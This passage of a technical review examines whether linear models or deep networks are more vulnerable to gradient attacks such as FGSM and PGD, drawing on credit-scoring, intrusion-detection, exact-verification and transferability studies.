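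Demontis and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on a model's complexity, and that regularisation can make a model more robust by shrinking its input gradients. They use a linear approximation of the loss, in which an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of the input gradient, so a shorter gradient means a smaller increase.

On this account, neither type of model is always the easier target. If a weakly regularised linear model gives an input a margin of 1 and has a gradient of length 5, an attacker needs a change of length 0.2 to reach the boundary. If a strongly regularised network gives the same margin with a gradient of length 2, the change has to be about 0.5. Regularising the linear model strongly and the network weakly could reverse the order. The margin matters as much as the gradient, since scaling up a model's scores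 increases both by the same factor and leaves the distance unchanged.

Demontis and colleagues also studied attacks computed on one model, called a surrogate, and then used on another. Simple models typically made better surrogates. A complex model's loss varies more irregularly, so a gradient attack on it can stop at a local maximum specific to its training data, and the resulting input may fail even on the same kind of model trained on different data. An attack computed on a simple model is more likely to find a change that also damages complex ones. This suggests that a gradient attack can do badly on a complex model even when damaging changes exist, and that testers should try examples from a linear surrogate on any network that seems to resist PGD.

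### Credit scoring with four movable features

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) made the comparison most relevant to the claim, because they ran FGSM and PGD on a linear model and two networks with the same data and budget. The models used data on about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform, to predict which borrowers would repay. They were a logistic regression, a network with three hidden layers, and a transformer, which learns how much each feature should influence how it processes the others.

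They scaled every continuous feature to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 0.1. An applicant can't alter a past bankruptcy or the lender's grade, so the attacks could change only features that applicants might misreport. That apparently left four features for the gradient attacks: annual income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance on revolving credit such as credit cards, and the share of that credit in use.

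Niewzwaag and colleagues measured performance mainly by ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a better score than a randomly chosen defaulted one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 |
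| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

FGSM and PGD reduced AUC most for logistic regression, as the claim predicts, but the differences between models are small. AUC fell by 0.042 for logistic regression, 0.037 for the transformer and 0.028 for the neural network.

FGSM and PGD gave identical results for logistic regression because one signed step is provably the worst case for a two-class linear model. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, so it reached the edge of the budget after ten steps and stayed there. The share of repaid loans that each model recognised did not change, which indicates that the attacks pushed defaulters towards the "repaid" class and left the other borrowers alone. On a linear model, FGSM raises each defaulter's score as far as the budget allows, so no other attack that changes only defaulters could lower the AUC further.

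The transformer's results under FGSM and PGD also match to three decimals, although no proof guarantees this. Its gradient probably kept the same signs within the budget for almost every loan. The neural network labelled only seven of 62,599 loans differently under the two attacks. This agreement doesn't prove that the attacks found the worst case on either network, because PGD started at the original input and could have missed the same damaging region as FGSM.

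Because only four features can change, an evaluator could check this directly. The budget has 16 corners, and a grid with steps of 0.01 has 21⁴, or about 194,000, points per loan. Testing all of them for a few hundred loans would come close to an exact search. The same approach is infeasible for an image with 784 pixels.

The small number of features also explains why the attacks did so little damage. In the linear model, an attacker can shift the score by at most 0.1 times the sum of the four weights' absolute values, while the features that applicants cannot change contribute to the score as before. A model that gave the four features no weight would be perfectly robust under this test. The gaps between models may therefore reflect how much each one relies on self-reported finances rather than differences between linear and deep models.

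The AUC under attack depends on which applicants misreport. The drop from 0.904 to 0.862 assumes that only future defaulters do. If every applicant made the same changes to their features, their logistic regression scores would all rise by the same amount and the AUC would stay at 0.904, as long as no feature reached the end of its range.

### DeepFool and a second set of loans

DeepFool, the attack in the last column of the table, repeatedly treats the model as linear, computes the shortest step to the decision boundary and takes it. It does the most damage to the transformer, which reverses the order found with FGSM and PGD. The reversal did not hold in further tests, in which Niewzwaag and colleagues averaged the results over several ways of splitting the loans into training and test data and repeated the experiment on about a tenth as many loans from Prosper, another lending platform.

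| Model | Lending Club average: no attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Prosper average: no attack | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.702 | 0.666 | 0.635 |
| Neural network | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.698 | 0.588 | 0.545 |
| Transformer | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.872 | 0.711 | 0.643 | 0.638 |

In the Lending Club averages, all three models are within 0.001 of one another under DeepFool. The transformer's figure is 0.016 higher than in the main results, a change larger than the biggest gap between models under FGSM there, so the FGSM ranking is fragile too.

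On Prosper, the order under FGSM is the opposite of what the claim predicts. AUC fell by 0.110 for the neural network, 0.068 for the transformer and 0.036 for logistic regression. Across splits, the standard deviation of the FGSM result was 0.029 for the neural network and 0.020 for logistic regression, so the gap of 0.078 between the two results is unlikely to be due to the choice of splits. Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the models, attacks and budget the same and chose the movable features on the same principle, but the linear model went from the most affected to the least when the lender changed.

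The DeepFool figures also need care because they do not correspond to any particular ε. DeepFool has no budget and stops just past the boundary. On a linear model, it should always succeed if it can move even one feature with a non-zero weight far enough. Yet in the main results, logistic regression still caught 56% of the defaulters after DeepFool, compared with 76% before. Something must have stopped the attack, perhaps a requirement that the features stay between 0 and 1. If so, the results depend on the range of the four features as well as on the distance to the boundary.

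### When an attack seems to improve the model

Niewzwaag and colleagues also trained each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked examples. After training on FGSM examples, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.898 on unaltered loans and 0.947 on loans altered by FGSM, while the transformer had AUCs of 0.901 and 0.980. Taken at face value, these results mean that both models judged borrowers better when the defaulters' data had been altered.

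Logistic regression caught 71% of defaulters on the unaltered loans and 87% on the altered ones. According to the paper, this is because the attack leaves a recognisable mark. It moves the self-reported features of defaulters by a fixed 0.1 and leaves other borrowers unchanged. A model that sees many such examples, all labelled as defaults, can learn that this pattern means default, which makes the altered loans easier to classify than unaltered ones.

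The proof for linear models implies that FGSM computed on the retrained logistic regression itself could only have raised a defaulter's score or left it unchanged, so the AUC could not have risen. Unless the attack contained an error, the attacker must have used a different model to alter the loans, most likely the one trained without attacks. An attacker who knew the retrained model would avoid the pattern it had learned to recognise, or submit the true figures. The AUCs of 0.947 and 0.980 therefore don't measure robustness to a white-box attack, and they can't show which type of model gains most from adversarial training.

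The paper treats the smaller improvement from training on DeepFool examples as a genuine strengthening of the decision boundary. However, logistic regression trained this way had an AUC of 0.901 on unaltered loans and 0.918 on loans altered by FGSM. A white-box attack on the model could not have produced that result either.

### Intrusion detection and the random forest

A study of network security seems to show that a simpler model fails much more badly than deep ones. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to sort network traffic into harmless flows and eleven kinds of attack. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The others were a network they call a CNN, although it consists of six fully connected layers, and a long short-term memory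 network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences. The researchers measured ε in standard deviations of each feature.

| Attack | Six-layer network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so neither FGSM nor PGD can attack a forest directly. Raj and colleagues used the six-layer network as a surrogate, computing the altered inputs on it and then giving them to the forest.

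The columns of the table thus describe different attacks. Each network was tested on changes designed for it, and the forest on changes designed for another model. This should have favoured the forest, but its performance collapsed under changes of 0.01, while the six-layer network lost fewer than four points under FGSM changes of the same size. This is evidence that this particular forest was fragile, but not evidence about linear models, because the study didn't include one and a forest is highly non-linear.

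The forest's accuracy stays between 26.6% and 28.0% across all attacks and budgets. Harmless traffic makes up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled every flow harmless would score almost the same. Raj and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the trees' sharp thresholds. The features may also have contributed, since they include each flow's time and a numerical code for its identity. If the recorded attacks took place at particular times, the forest could have learned those times and failed once the values changed slightly.

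In a separate test, Raj and colleagues added random noise to the features and again judged the forest unsuitable. If noise alone does comparable damage, the forest's collapse has little to do with gradients. Li and colleagues, citing work on tree ensembles, note that methods for finding the best possible attack exist for some types of model. Such a method would measure the forest's robustness without a surrogate.

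The distance scores in the study also do not show which model is more robust. Raj and colleagues call them CLEVER scores, after a method for estimating the minimum adversarial distance, but their formula averages the distances between examples of the same class. The formula does not involve a model, so it cannot show how far an input lies from any model's decision boundary.

At ε = 0.1, PGD left each of the two networks with about 21 points less accuracy than FGSM did, whereas in the credit study the two attacks had almost the same effect. The attacks could change all 30 of the intrusion detectors' features. This may explain the larger gap, because a network's gradient can change in more ways within the budget when more features can move, but the networks and data also differed.

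That freedom also makes the attacks less realistic. The features include the minimum, mean and maximum packet length in a flow, and real traffic cannot have a minimum above its mean. An attack that changes each value separately can produce such combinations, and Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks would break packets. An intruder limited to working traffic has fewer options, so the networks could be more accurate under attack in practice than the table suggests.

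## How close the attacks come to the exact worst case on networks

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a network that keeps 70% accuracy under PGD may be robust, or PGD may have missed damaging changes to some inputs. For every input it finishes, an exact solver either finds a damaging change or proves that none exists.

### Writing a network as a list of constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the search for a damaging change into a mixed-integer linear program, which is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities when some of the numbers must be integers. Every part of the attacker's problem except the ReLU already has this form. Each feature must stay within ε of its original value, and each weighted sum is linear in the outputs of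 the previous layer.

Suppose a unit receives the weighted sum z and outputs y = max(0, z). The solver first works out a lower limit l and an upper limit u for z over the whole budget. If two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and their weights are 2 and −1, for example, z must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. There are then three cases:

- If u is 0 or less, the unit is always off, so y = 0.
- If l is 0 or more, the unit is always on, so y = z.
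- If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, which means the attacker may be able to switch it.

For each unstable unit, the program gains a variable a, which must be 0 (off) or 1 (on), and four constraints:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The constraints also rule out the wrong value of a. For example, if z is 1, setting a to 0 would require y to be both at least 1 and at most 0.

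The last constraint requires some wrong class to score higher than the true class. If the solver finds values that satisfy every constraint, they include a successful adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the input is robust. The solver can also search for the smallest ε that allows a solution, which is the minimum adversarial distance.

Once every a has a value, the network is linear and the rest is an ordinary linear program, which computers solve quickly. But k unstable units allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of values, or about 36 million billion for 55 units. Solvers avoid checking most of them by first letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which can only give the attacker more freedom. If there is still no solution, the input is robust. Otherwise the solver sets one a to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process for each case.

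One of Tjeng and colleagues' networks had an average of 55 unstable units per image. The solver finished at least half of the images without splitting the problem into cases, but for one image it had to examine more than 100,000 cases.

A two-class linear model has no units that can switch. Its program therefore contains no on/off variables, and FGSM already gives the solution.

### What makes a network slow to check

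A solver's running time depends less on the size of the network than on how many of its units are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages for MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. "Certified training" here means training that lowers a guaranteed upper limit on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD training uses examples generated by the PGD attack.

| Network | ReLU units | Unstable units | Time per image |
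|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 seconds |
| Same design, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 136 seconds |
| Larger convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 seconds |
| One hidden layer, another form of certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 seconds |

The smallest network took the solver the longest. It had many unstable units, and it was the only network for which the solver could not rule out any of the wrong classes in advance.

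Tight limits on z also save time, because they show that more units are stable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits for all possible images instead of only those within the budget, the average time for the first network in the table rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

The largest network checked was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 units. At ε = 8/255, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But the network misclassified 73% of the images before any attack, so this isn't evidence that solvers could handle an accurate network of the same size.

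*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) applied a faster method to a network for which an exact solver was too slow. The network had 1.8 million hidden units and classified reduced-size ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The method passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. It can prove that an input is robust, but if it fails, the input may still be robust. At ε = 1/255, it proved robustness for about 6% of the images. These results date from 2017 and 2018, so they don't mark the limit of current solvers.

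### How often PGD finds an existing weakness

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and the solver on MNIST networks trained to resist attacks. For five combinations of network and budget, the solver finished on all 10,000 test images, so the exact error rate under attack is known. The published error rates include images that the network misclassified before the attack. The last column excludes these and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images on which PGD succeeded.

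| Network and budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Vulnerable images found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training, ε = 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| Fully connected, PGD training, ε = 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 88% |
| Convolutional, certified training, ε = 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| Convolutional, certified training, ε = 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
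| Convolutional, certified training, ε = 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD overstated the networks' robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, because few images were vulnerable. At ε = 0.4, it overstated robust accuracy by 9.8 points. The solver also found a damaging change on every image where PGD had found one.

PGD's success rate does not always fall as the budget grows. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same kind of comparison on fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers and certified training. PGD succeeded on 88% to 91% of the vulnerable images at each of the four budgets from 0.1 to 0.4.

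For some networks, the solver ran out of time, so the share of vulnerable images that PGD finds remains uncertain. Tjeng and colleagues' convolutional network with PGD training had an error rate of 4.10% under PGD. The true worst-case rate lies between 4.21% and 7.21%, so PGD could have found anywhere from just over half to nearly all of the vulnerable images. The uncertainty matters because PGD training is the more widely used defence, and a network trained on PGD's examples might be especially good at resisting PGD but not other attacks.

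### Why PGD misses changes near the edge of the budget

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable digits by their minimum adversarial distance and attacked each one with PGD from a single random start, using the four convolutional networks in the table. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. For images at the same distance, the success rate was lower on networks trained for larger budgets.

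Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if its starting point leads to a damaging change. If the minimum distance is far below ε, damaging changes usually fill a large part of the budget, and many starting points lead to one. If the distance is only just below ε, damaging changes may fill only a small part of it. A two-class linear model has no such hard cases, even when the minimum distance is 99.9% of ε.

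Because of this pattern, counting missed images can make PGD look further from the optimum than it is. For example, an image with a minimum distance of 0.099 counts as a complete miss at ε = 0.1, although PGD might find a damaging change at ε = 0.11. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could also exploit this pattern to make a network look robust under PGD when it isn't, by training it so that as many damaging changes as possible lie just inside the budget.

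### What restarts add

Random restarts give PGD more chances to start from a point that leads to a successful attack, but they don't guarantee that it finds one. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts, with ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found a change within the same ε that made the network classify it as a 2.

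One possible cause is that PGD oscillates, which it can do even with a single feature. With many features, it can move back and forth between opposite faces of the budget without reaching the corner that contains the damaging change. If nearly all starting points lead into the same cycle, ten restarts are little better than one.

Gowal and colleagues used the same PGD settings to test their other networks and then ran an exact solver with a time limit. They counted every unresolved image as vulnerable, so the true error rates may be lower than the ones they verified, and PGD's share of the vulnerable images may be higher than these figures:

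| Images and budget | Training | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Verified error, at most | Vulnerable images found by PGD, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Interval limits | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 90% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Interval limits | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 70% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Earlier certified method | 13.52% | 26.16% | 26.92% | 94% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.4 | Interval limits | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | 66% |
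| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Interval limits | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 84% |

The third row allows a rough comparison with Tjeng and colleagues, who used the same family of certified training methods at ε = 0.3. PGD found 79% of the vulnerable images in their test and at least 94% here. The ten restarts and 200 steps probably explain part of the difference, but the two groups trained separate networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarts. In the second row, PGD missed up to 30% of the vulnerable images, so even many restarts may not always be enough.

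### The distance an attack finds and the shortest distance

Another test compares the size of the change an attack finds with the smallest change that works. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) applies this test to the Carlini and Wagner attack, not to PGD. The Carlini and Wagner attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises that size plus a penalty that falls to zero once the network outputs the attacker's target class.

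The solver could handle only a tiny network, so Carlini and colleagues used one with three layers of 24 hidden units, which classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They took ten images of digits and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases. They then repeated the experiment on a version of the network trained with PGD.

| Network and norm | Cases the solver finished | Average distance found by the attack | Average shortest distance | Average reduction |
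|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD training, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

According to the paper's conclusion, the attack often comes within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum, which differs slightly from the averages in the paper's results. The attack did worse than average in many cases, where the shortest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one it found. For one image of the digit 9 on the network trained with PGD, the difference ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on the attacker's target class.

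The large gaps arose because gradient descent first moved away from the best solution and then settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the digit slightly towards the best solution before starting the attack, the attack converged to that solution. Moving the digit in random directions made little difference. Since an attacker doesn't know the best direction in advance, this suggests that random restarts would also help less than one might hope.

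The experiment also offers some support for PGD, because both attacks rely on gradients and there was no sign that PGD training had merely taught the network to evade them. In the 35 cases that the solver finished on both networks, PGD training raised the average shortest distance to a damaging change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. The attack's average gap from the shortest distance was 12.3% on the undefended network and 11.2% on the defended one. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the shortest distance fell after the defence.

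The solver timed out on more than half of the ℓ∞ cases for the undefended network. If the attack did worse on those cases, the average would understate the network's true gap.

### When the certificate is the weak part

The gap between PGD and a certificate is much larger than the gap between PGD and the exact optimum. A certified distance is one within which a method can prove that no damaging change exists. The true minimum distance is at least the certified distance and at most the distance at which PGD succeeds. Salman and colleagues tested ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, PGD's distances were 1.5 to 5 times the certified ones, for both undefended networks and networks with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.

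Read carelessly, a ratio of 5 could suggest that PGD finds changes five times larger than necessary. But the certificates rest on a relaxation, which replaces each unstable ReLU with a looser condition that is easier to compute. It allows every output y that satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

A ReLU outputs 0 when its input z is 0, but if z can vary from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows any output up to 0.5 at that point. The method must therefore account for changes that no attacker could produce. These errors add up across units, and loose limits in one layer loosen the limits in the next.

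Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible relaxation that treats each layer separately, but it improved the certificates only slightly.

Two other results suggest that the certificates are the main cause of the gap. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact minimum distance on small undefended MNIST networks and found that the best certified distance under an ℓ∞ budget was less than half of it, a gap that doesn't depend on any attack. When Salman and colleagues tested networks whose training had made this kind of certificate tight, the ratio of PGD's distance to the certified distance fell below 1.5. PGD may still contribute to the gap on particular images, but we can't tell how much from the ratio alone.

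### AutoAttack and the path PGD takes

When a network is too large for exact checking and its certificates are too loose to help, evaluators can only run better attacks. Restarts repeat one method, so they can all fail for the same reason. AutoAttack is meant to avoid this by combining different attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse under AutoAttack.

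To look for signs of robustness in the path that PGD takes, Durgule trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST in three ways and measured its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with three random restarts.

| Training | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD examples at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| PGD examples at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

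For each network, Durgule then recorded single attacks at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly. The undefended network misclassified many images after the first step, which moved each pixel by at most 0.025 from a random start. The network trained at ε = 0.2 kept classifying many images correctly through all 20 steps.

The average loss at the end of the attack was almost the same for the two defended networks, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts this with the 60-point gap in their accuracy at ε = 0.2 and concludes that the loss is a poor guide to robustness. However, the recorded attacks used ε = 0.1, where the two networks' accuracies differ by only about two points, so we would expect similar losses. A fair test would compare the losses at ε = 0.2.

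At the first step of PGD, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. Yet the network trained at ε = 0.2 was slightly more robust against PGD, even at ε = 0.1. Either a network can be robust even though its gradient keeps changing direction, or the changing gradient made PGD miss perturbations that would have done more damage. The study used neither AutoAttack nor an exact solver, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

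Durgule takes the loss levelling off within 20 steps as evidence that the attack had run long enough. This shows only that further steps along the same path would gain little, because PGD also levels off at local maxima below the exact worst case.

### Undefended and defended networks

On undefended networks, PGD often succeeds on so many images that no solver is needed to show it is close to the exact worst case. Gowal and colleagues' ordinarily trained MNIST network had an error rate of 99.57% under PGD at ε = 0.2, so PGD missed a damaging change on at most 0.43% of the images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the error rate was 100%.

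Because these networks fail almost completely under PGD, FGSM can also be compared with the exact worst case. PGD showed that almost every image was vulnerable on Lee and Chandrakasan's larger CIFAR-10 network. The network's accuracy under FGSM was 21.90%, so FGSM's single step found a damaging change for 76% of the vulnerable images. On their SVHN network, the share was between 48% and 50%.

At smaller budgets, the evidence for undefended networks is incomplete. Salman and colleagues attacked one with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST:

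| Budget | Error under PGD | Lowest possible true error | Highest possible true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% |
| ε = 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% |
| ε = 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% | 94.04% |

At ε = 0.05, the solver found no more vulnerable images than PGD did, but it failed to reach an answer within an hour for 41% of the test set, so PGD may have found every vulnerable image at this ε or missed many.

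On defended networks, PGD found between 57% and 89% of the vulnerable images in Tjeng and colleagues' exact comparisons. With ten restarts, Gowal and colleagues' version found at least 66% to 94% of the vulnerable images on the MNIST networks in the table above. Restarts therefore make PGD more reliable but don't make it exact. None of these studies compared FGSM with a solver on a defended network. Carlini and colleagues say only that single-step methods do substantially worse than iterative ones.

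When networks are compared with linear models, the size of the error in percentage points matters most. On the defended networks that Tjeng and colleagues and Salman and colleagues could check completely, PGD overstated robust accuracy by at most 9.8 points. If such a network's accuracy under PGD is 20 points higher than a two-class linear model's, the changes PGD missed probably don't explain the whole difference. The same lead under FGSM could come entirely from missed changes, as the undefended CIFAR-10 network shows. The solvers often ran out of time on networks trained with PGD, so the error on those networks could be larger.

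## How linear trained networks are

On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, FGSM found a damaging change for about three quarters of the vulnerable images. FGSM takes a single signed step, which is exact only for a two-class linear model. The best-known explanation for its success on deep networks is that trained networks are close to linear.

### The linear explanation

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they argued that networks built from nearly linear units fail much as linear models do. The usual explanation at the time was extreme non-linearity, with adversarial examples lying in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Even networks of sigmoid units fit the linear account, because designers tune them so that most units stay in the nearly linear middle of their range.

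If deep networks fail because they are nearly linear, it is hard to explain why FGSM and PGD would damage them less than linear models. Only a network's departures from linearity could help it resist a linear attack, so its advantage over a linear model should be small. PGD should also do little more damage than FGSM, because recomputing an almost constant gradient changes it little, but on undefended networks PGD does much more damage.

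### Class scores along the attack direction

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 along its FGSM direction and plotted the score that an ordinarily trained maxout network gave each digit. The curves look like a few long straight segments. Once ε is large enough to cause a wrong answer, the answer stays wrong over a wide range of ε. At least along this line, adversarial examples do not lie in tiny pockets, and the direction of the change matters more than its exact size.

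Every unit in a maxout or ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the scores are piecewise linear along any line through input space. Straight segments alone are therefore little evidence that the network is nearly linear. The evidence for near-linearity is the small number of visible bends, but a plot for one image can contain many bends too small to see.

Networks also resemble linear models far from their training data, where a linear model's scores grow more extreme with distance. Goodfellow and colleagues gave several classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The error rate was 98.35% for a maxout network, 59.8% for a linear softmax model and 0% for an RBF network, whose confidence falls with distance from the training data. However, these noise images are much further from real digits than any common attack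 would move an image, so the result is only weak evidence about linearity within the attack budget.

### When models make the same mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that all trained networks resemble a linear model trained on the same data. If so, a network and a linear model should make the same mistakes on attacked images. To test this, they attacked a deep maxout network and gave the images that fooled it to two shallow models.

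| How often the second model gave the maxout network's wrong answer | Linear softmax model | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| On all images that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Only on images that the second model also got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first row by the second shows that about 65% of these images also fooled the softmax model and 29% fooled the RBF network.

If mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two models would agree by chance 11% of the time. The spread is probably uneven. On the noise images, 45.3% of the maxout network's false answers were 5s, and a shared preference like this makes chance agreement more common. The RBF network is a better baseline than 11%, so the evidence for the linear explanation is the softmax model's 30-point lead over the RBF network.

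When both models misclassified a digit, the RBF network chose the same wrong class as the softmax model 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model, but claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes. Some digits also look alike, so any model that misclassifies a 4 may be likely to call it a 9.

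### Perturbations made for linear models

That test covered only transfer from a network to simpler models. If networks resemble linear models, a perturbation made for a linear model should also fool a network.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, tested transfer in both directions on MNIST. They trained 50 linear support vector machines and 50 moderately sized networks, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images. They attacked each model on 1,000 test images, using 40 steps of iterated FGSM and budgets from 0.01 to 0.40, and measured how well the other models classified the perturbed images.

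- Perturbations made for one support vector machine often fooled the others, and perturbations made for one network often fooled other networks.
- Perturbations made for networks did much better than random noise against support vector machines.
- Perturbations made for support vector machines did only slightly better than random noise against networks.

If networks and linear models failed for the same reason, perturbations should transfer in both directions. Perturbations made for support vector machines transferred weakly to networks. They did work on other support vector machines trained on different images, so the weak transfer is not due to peculiarities of individual machines.

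The result also conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' finding that simple models usually make better surrogates. They found that regularisation affects how well an attack transfers, so the conflict may arise because the two sets of linear models were regularised differently.

Charles and colleagues prove why perturbations transfer between linear models. Take the linear model that separates a training set with the widest possible margin, and call its weights v. A standard result gives v = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ, where no αᵢ is negative and the terms αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Now take any other linear model, with weights w and constant b, that classifies every training input correctly with a margin of at least m. Because the terms αᵢyᵢ add up to zero, including b makes no difference, and

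w·v = α₁y₁(w·x₁ + b) + … + αₙyₙ(w·xₙ + b) ≥ m(α₁ + … + αₙ) > 0

Moving an input of class y in the direction −y·v therefore lowers the other model's margin at a steady rate until its answer changes.

An attack computed on a linear model can fail on a network. Suppose one class contains the training input (0, 0) and the other contains (1, 1) and (1, −1). The widest-margin linear model uses only x₁ and puts its boundary at x₁ = 0.5, so an attack on (0, 0) raises x₁. A network with the score ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − 0.5 also classifies all three inputs correctly, but its score does not depend on x₁, so this attack never changes its prediction. Moving (0, 0) more than halfway to (1, 1) makes both models misclassify it.

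Charles and colleagues prove the same asymmetry for a family of networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights. Their theorems show why transfer can be one-sided, but because they allow input changes of any size, they don't predict how often transfer succeeds within a given ε.

### Counting the linear pieces

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured linearity directly with ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every bend in a network's output along a straight line between two inputs. For each ReLU unit in the first layer, ExactLine calculates where the unit's weighted sum crosses zero and splits the line there. It then does the same for each later layer on the resulting pieces. No unit switches on or off within a final piece, so the gradient is constant there.

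On lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, three convolutional networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces, excluding outliers. For a typical photograph, an FGSM step of 8/255 is about 6% as long as such a line, so at the same density it would cross roughly 150 pieces in the smallest network.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then took images that FGSM had changed successfully and counted the pieces between each original and its altered version. They compared this with the number of pieces along a line of the same length in a random direction. They did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the ratios for one of these datasets were as follows:

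| Training | Median ratio, FGSM direction to random direction | Range for the middle half of images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD examples | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI, a form of certified training | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

They conclude that the linear explanation rests on the false assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on the same linear piece. With ordinary training, the path between the two usually crosses from one linear piece to another more often than a random path does.

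The extra bends are weaker evidence against linearity than they appear. An FGSM step should shift many hidden units' weighted sums further than noise of the same size does, and so push more of them past zero. A 36% increase in the number of pieces is modest given how much more the FGSM step changes the output.

### Can many pieces share one gradient?

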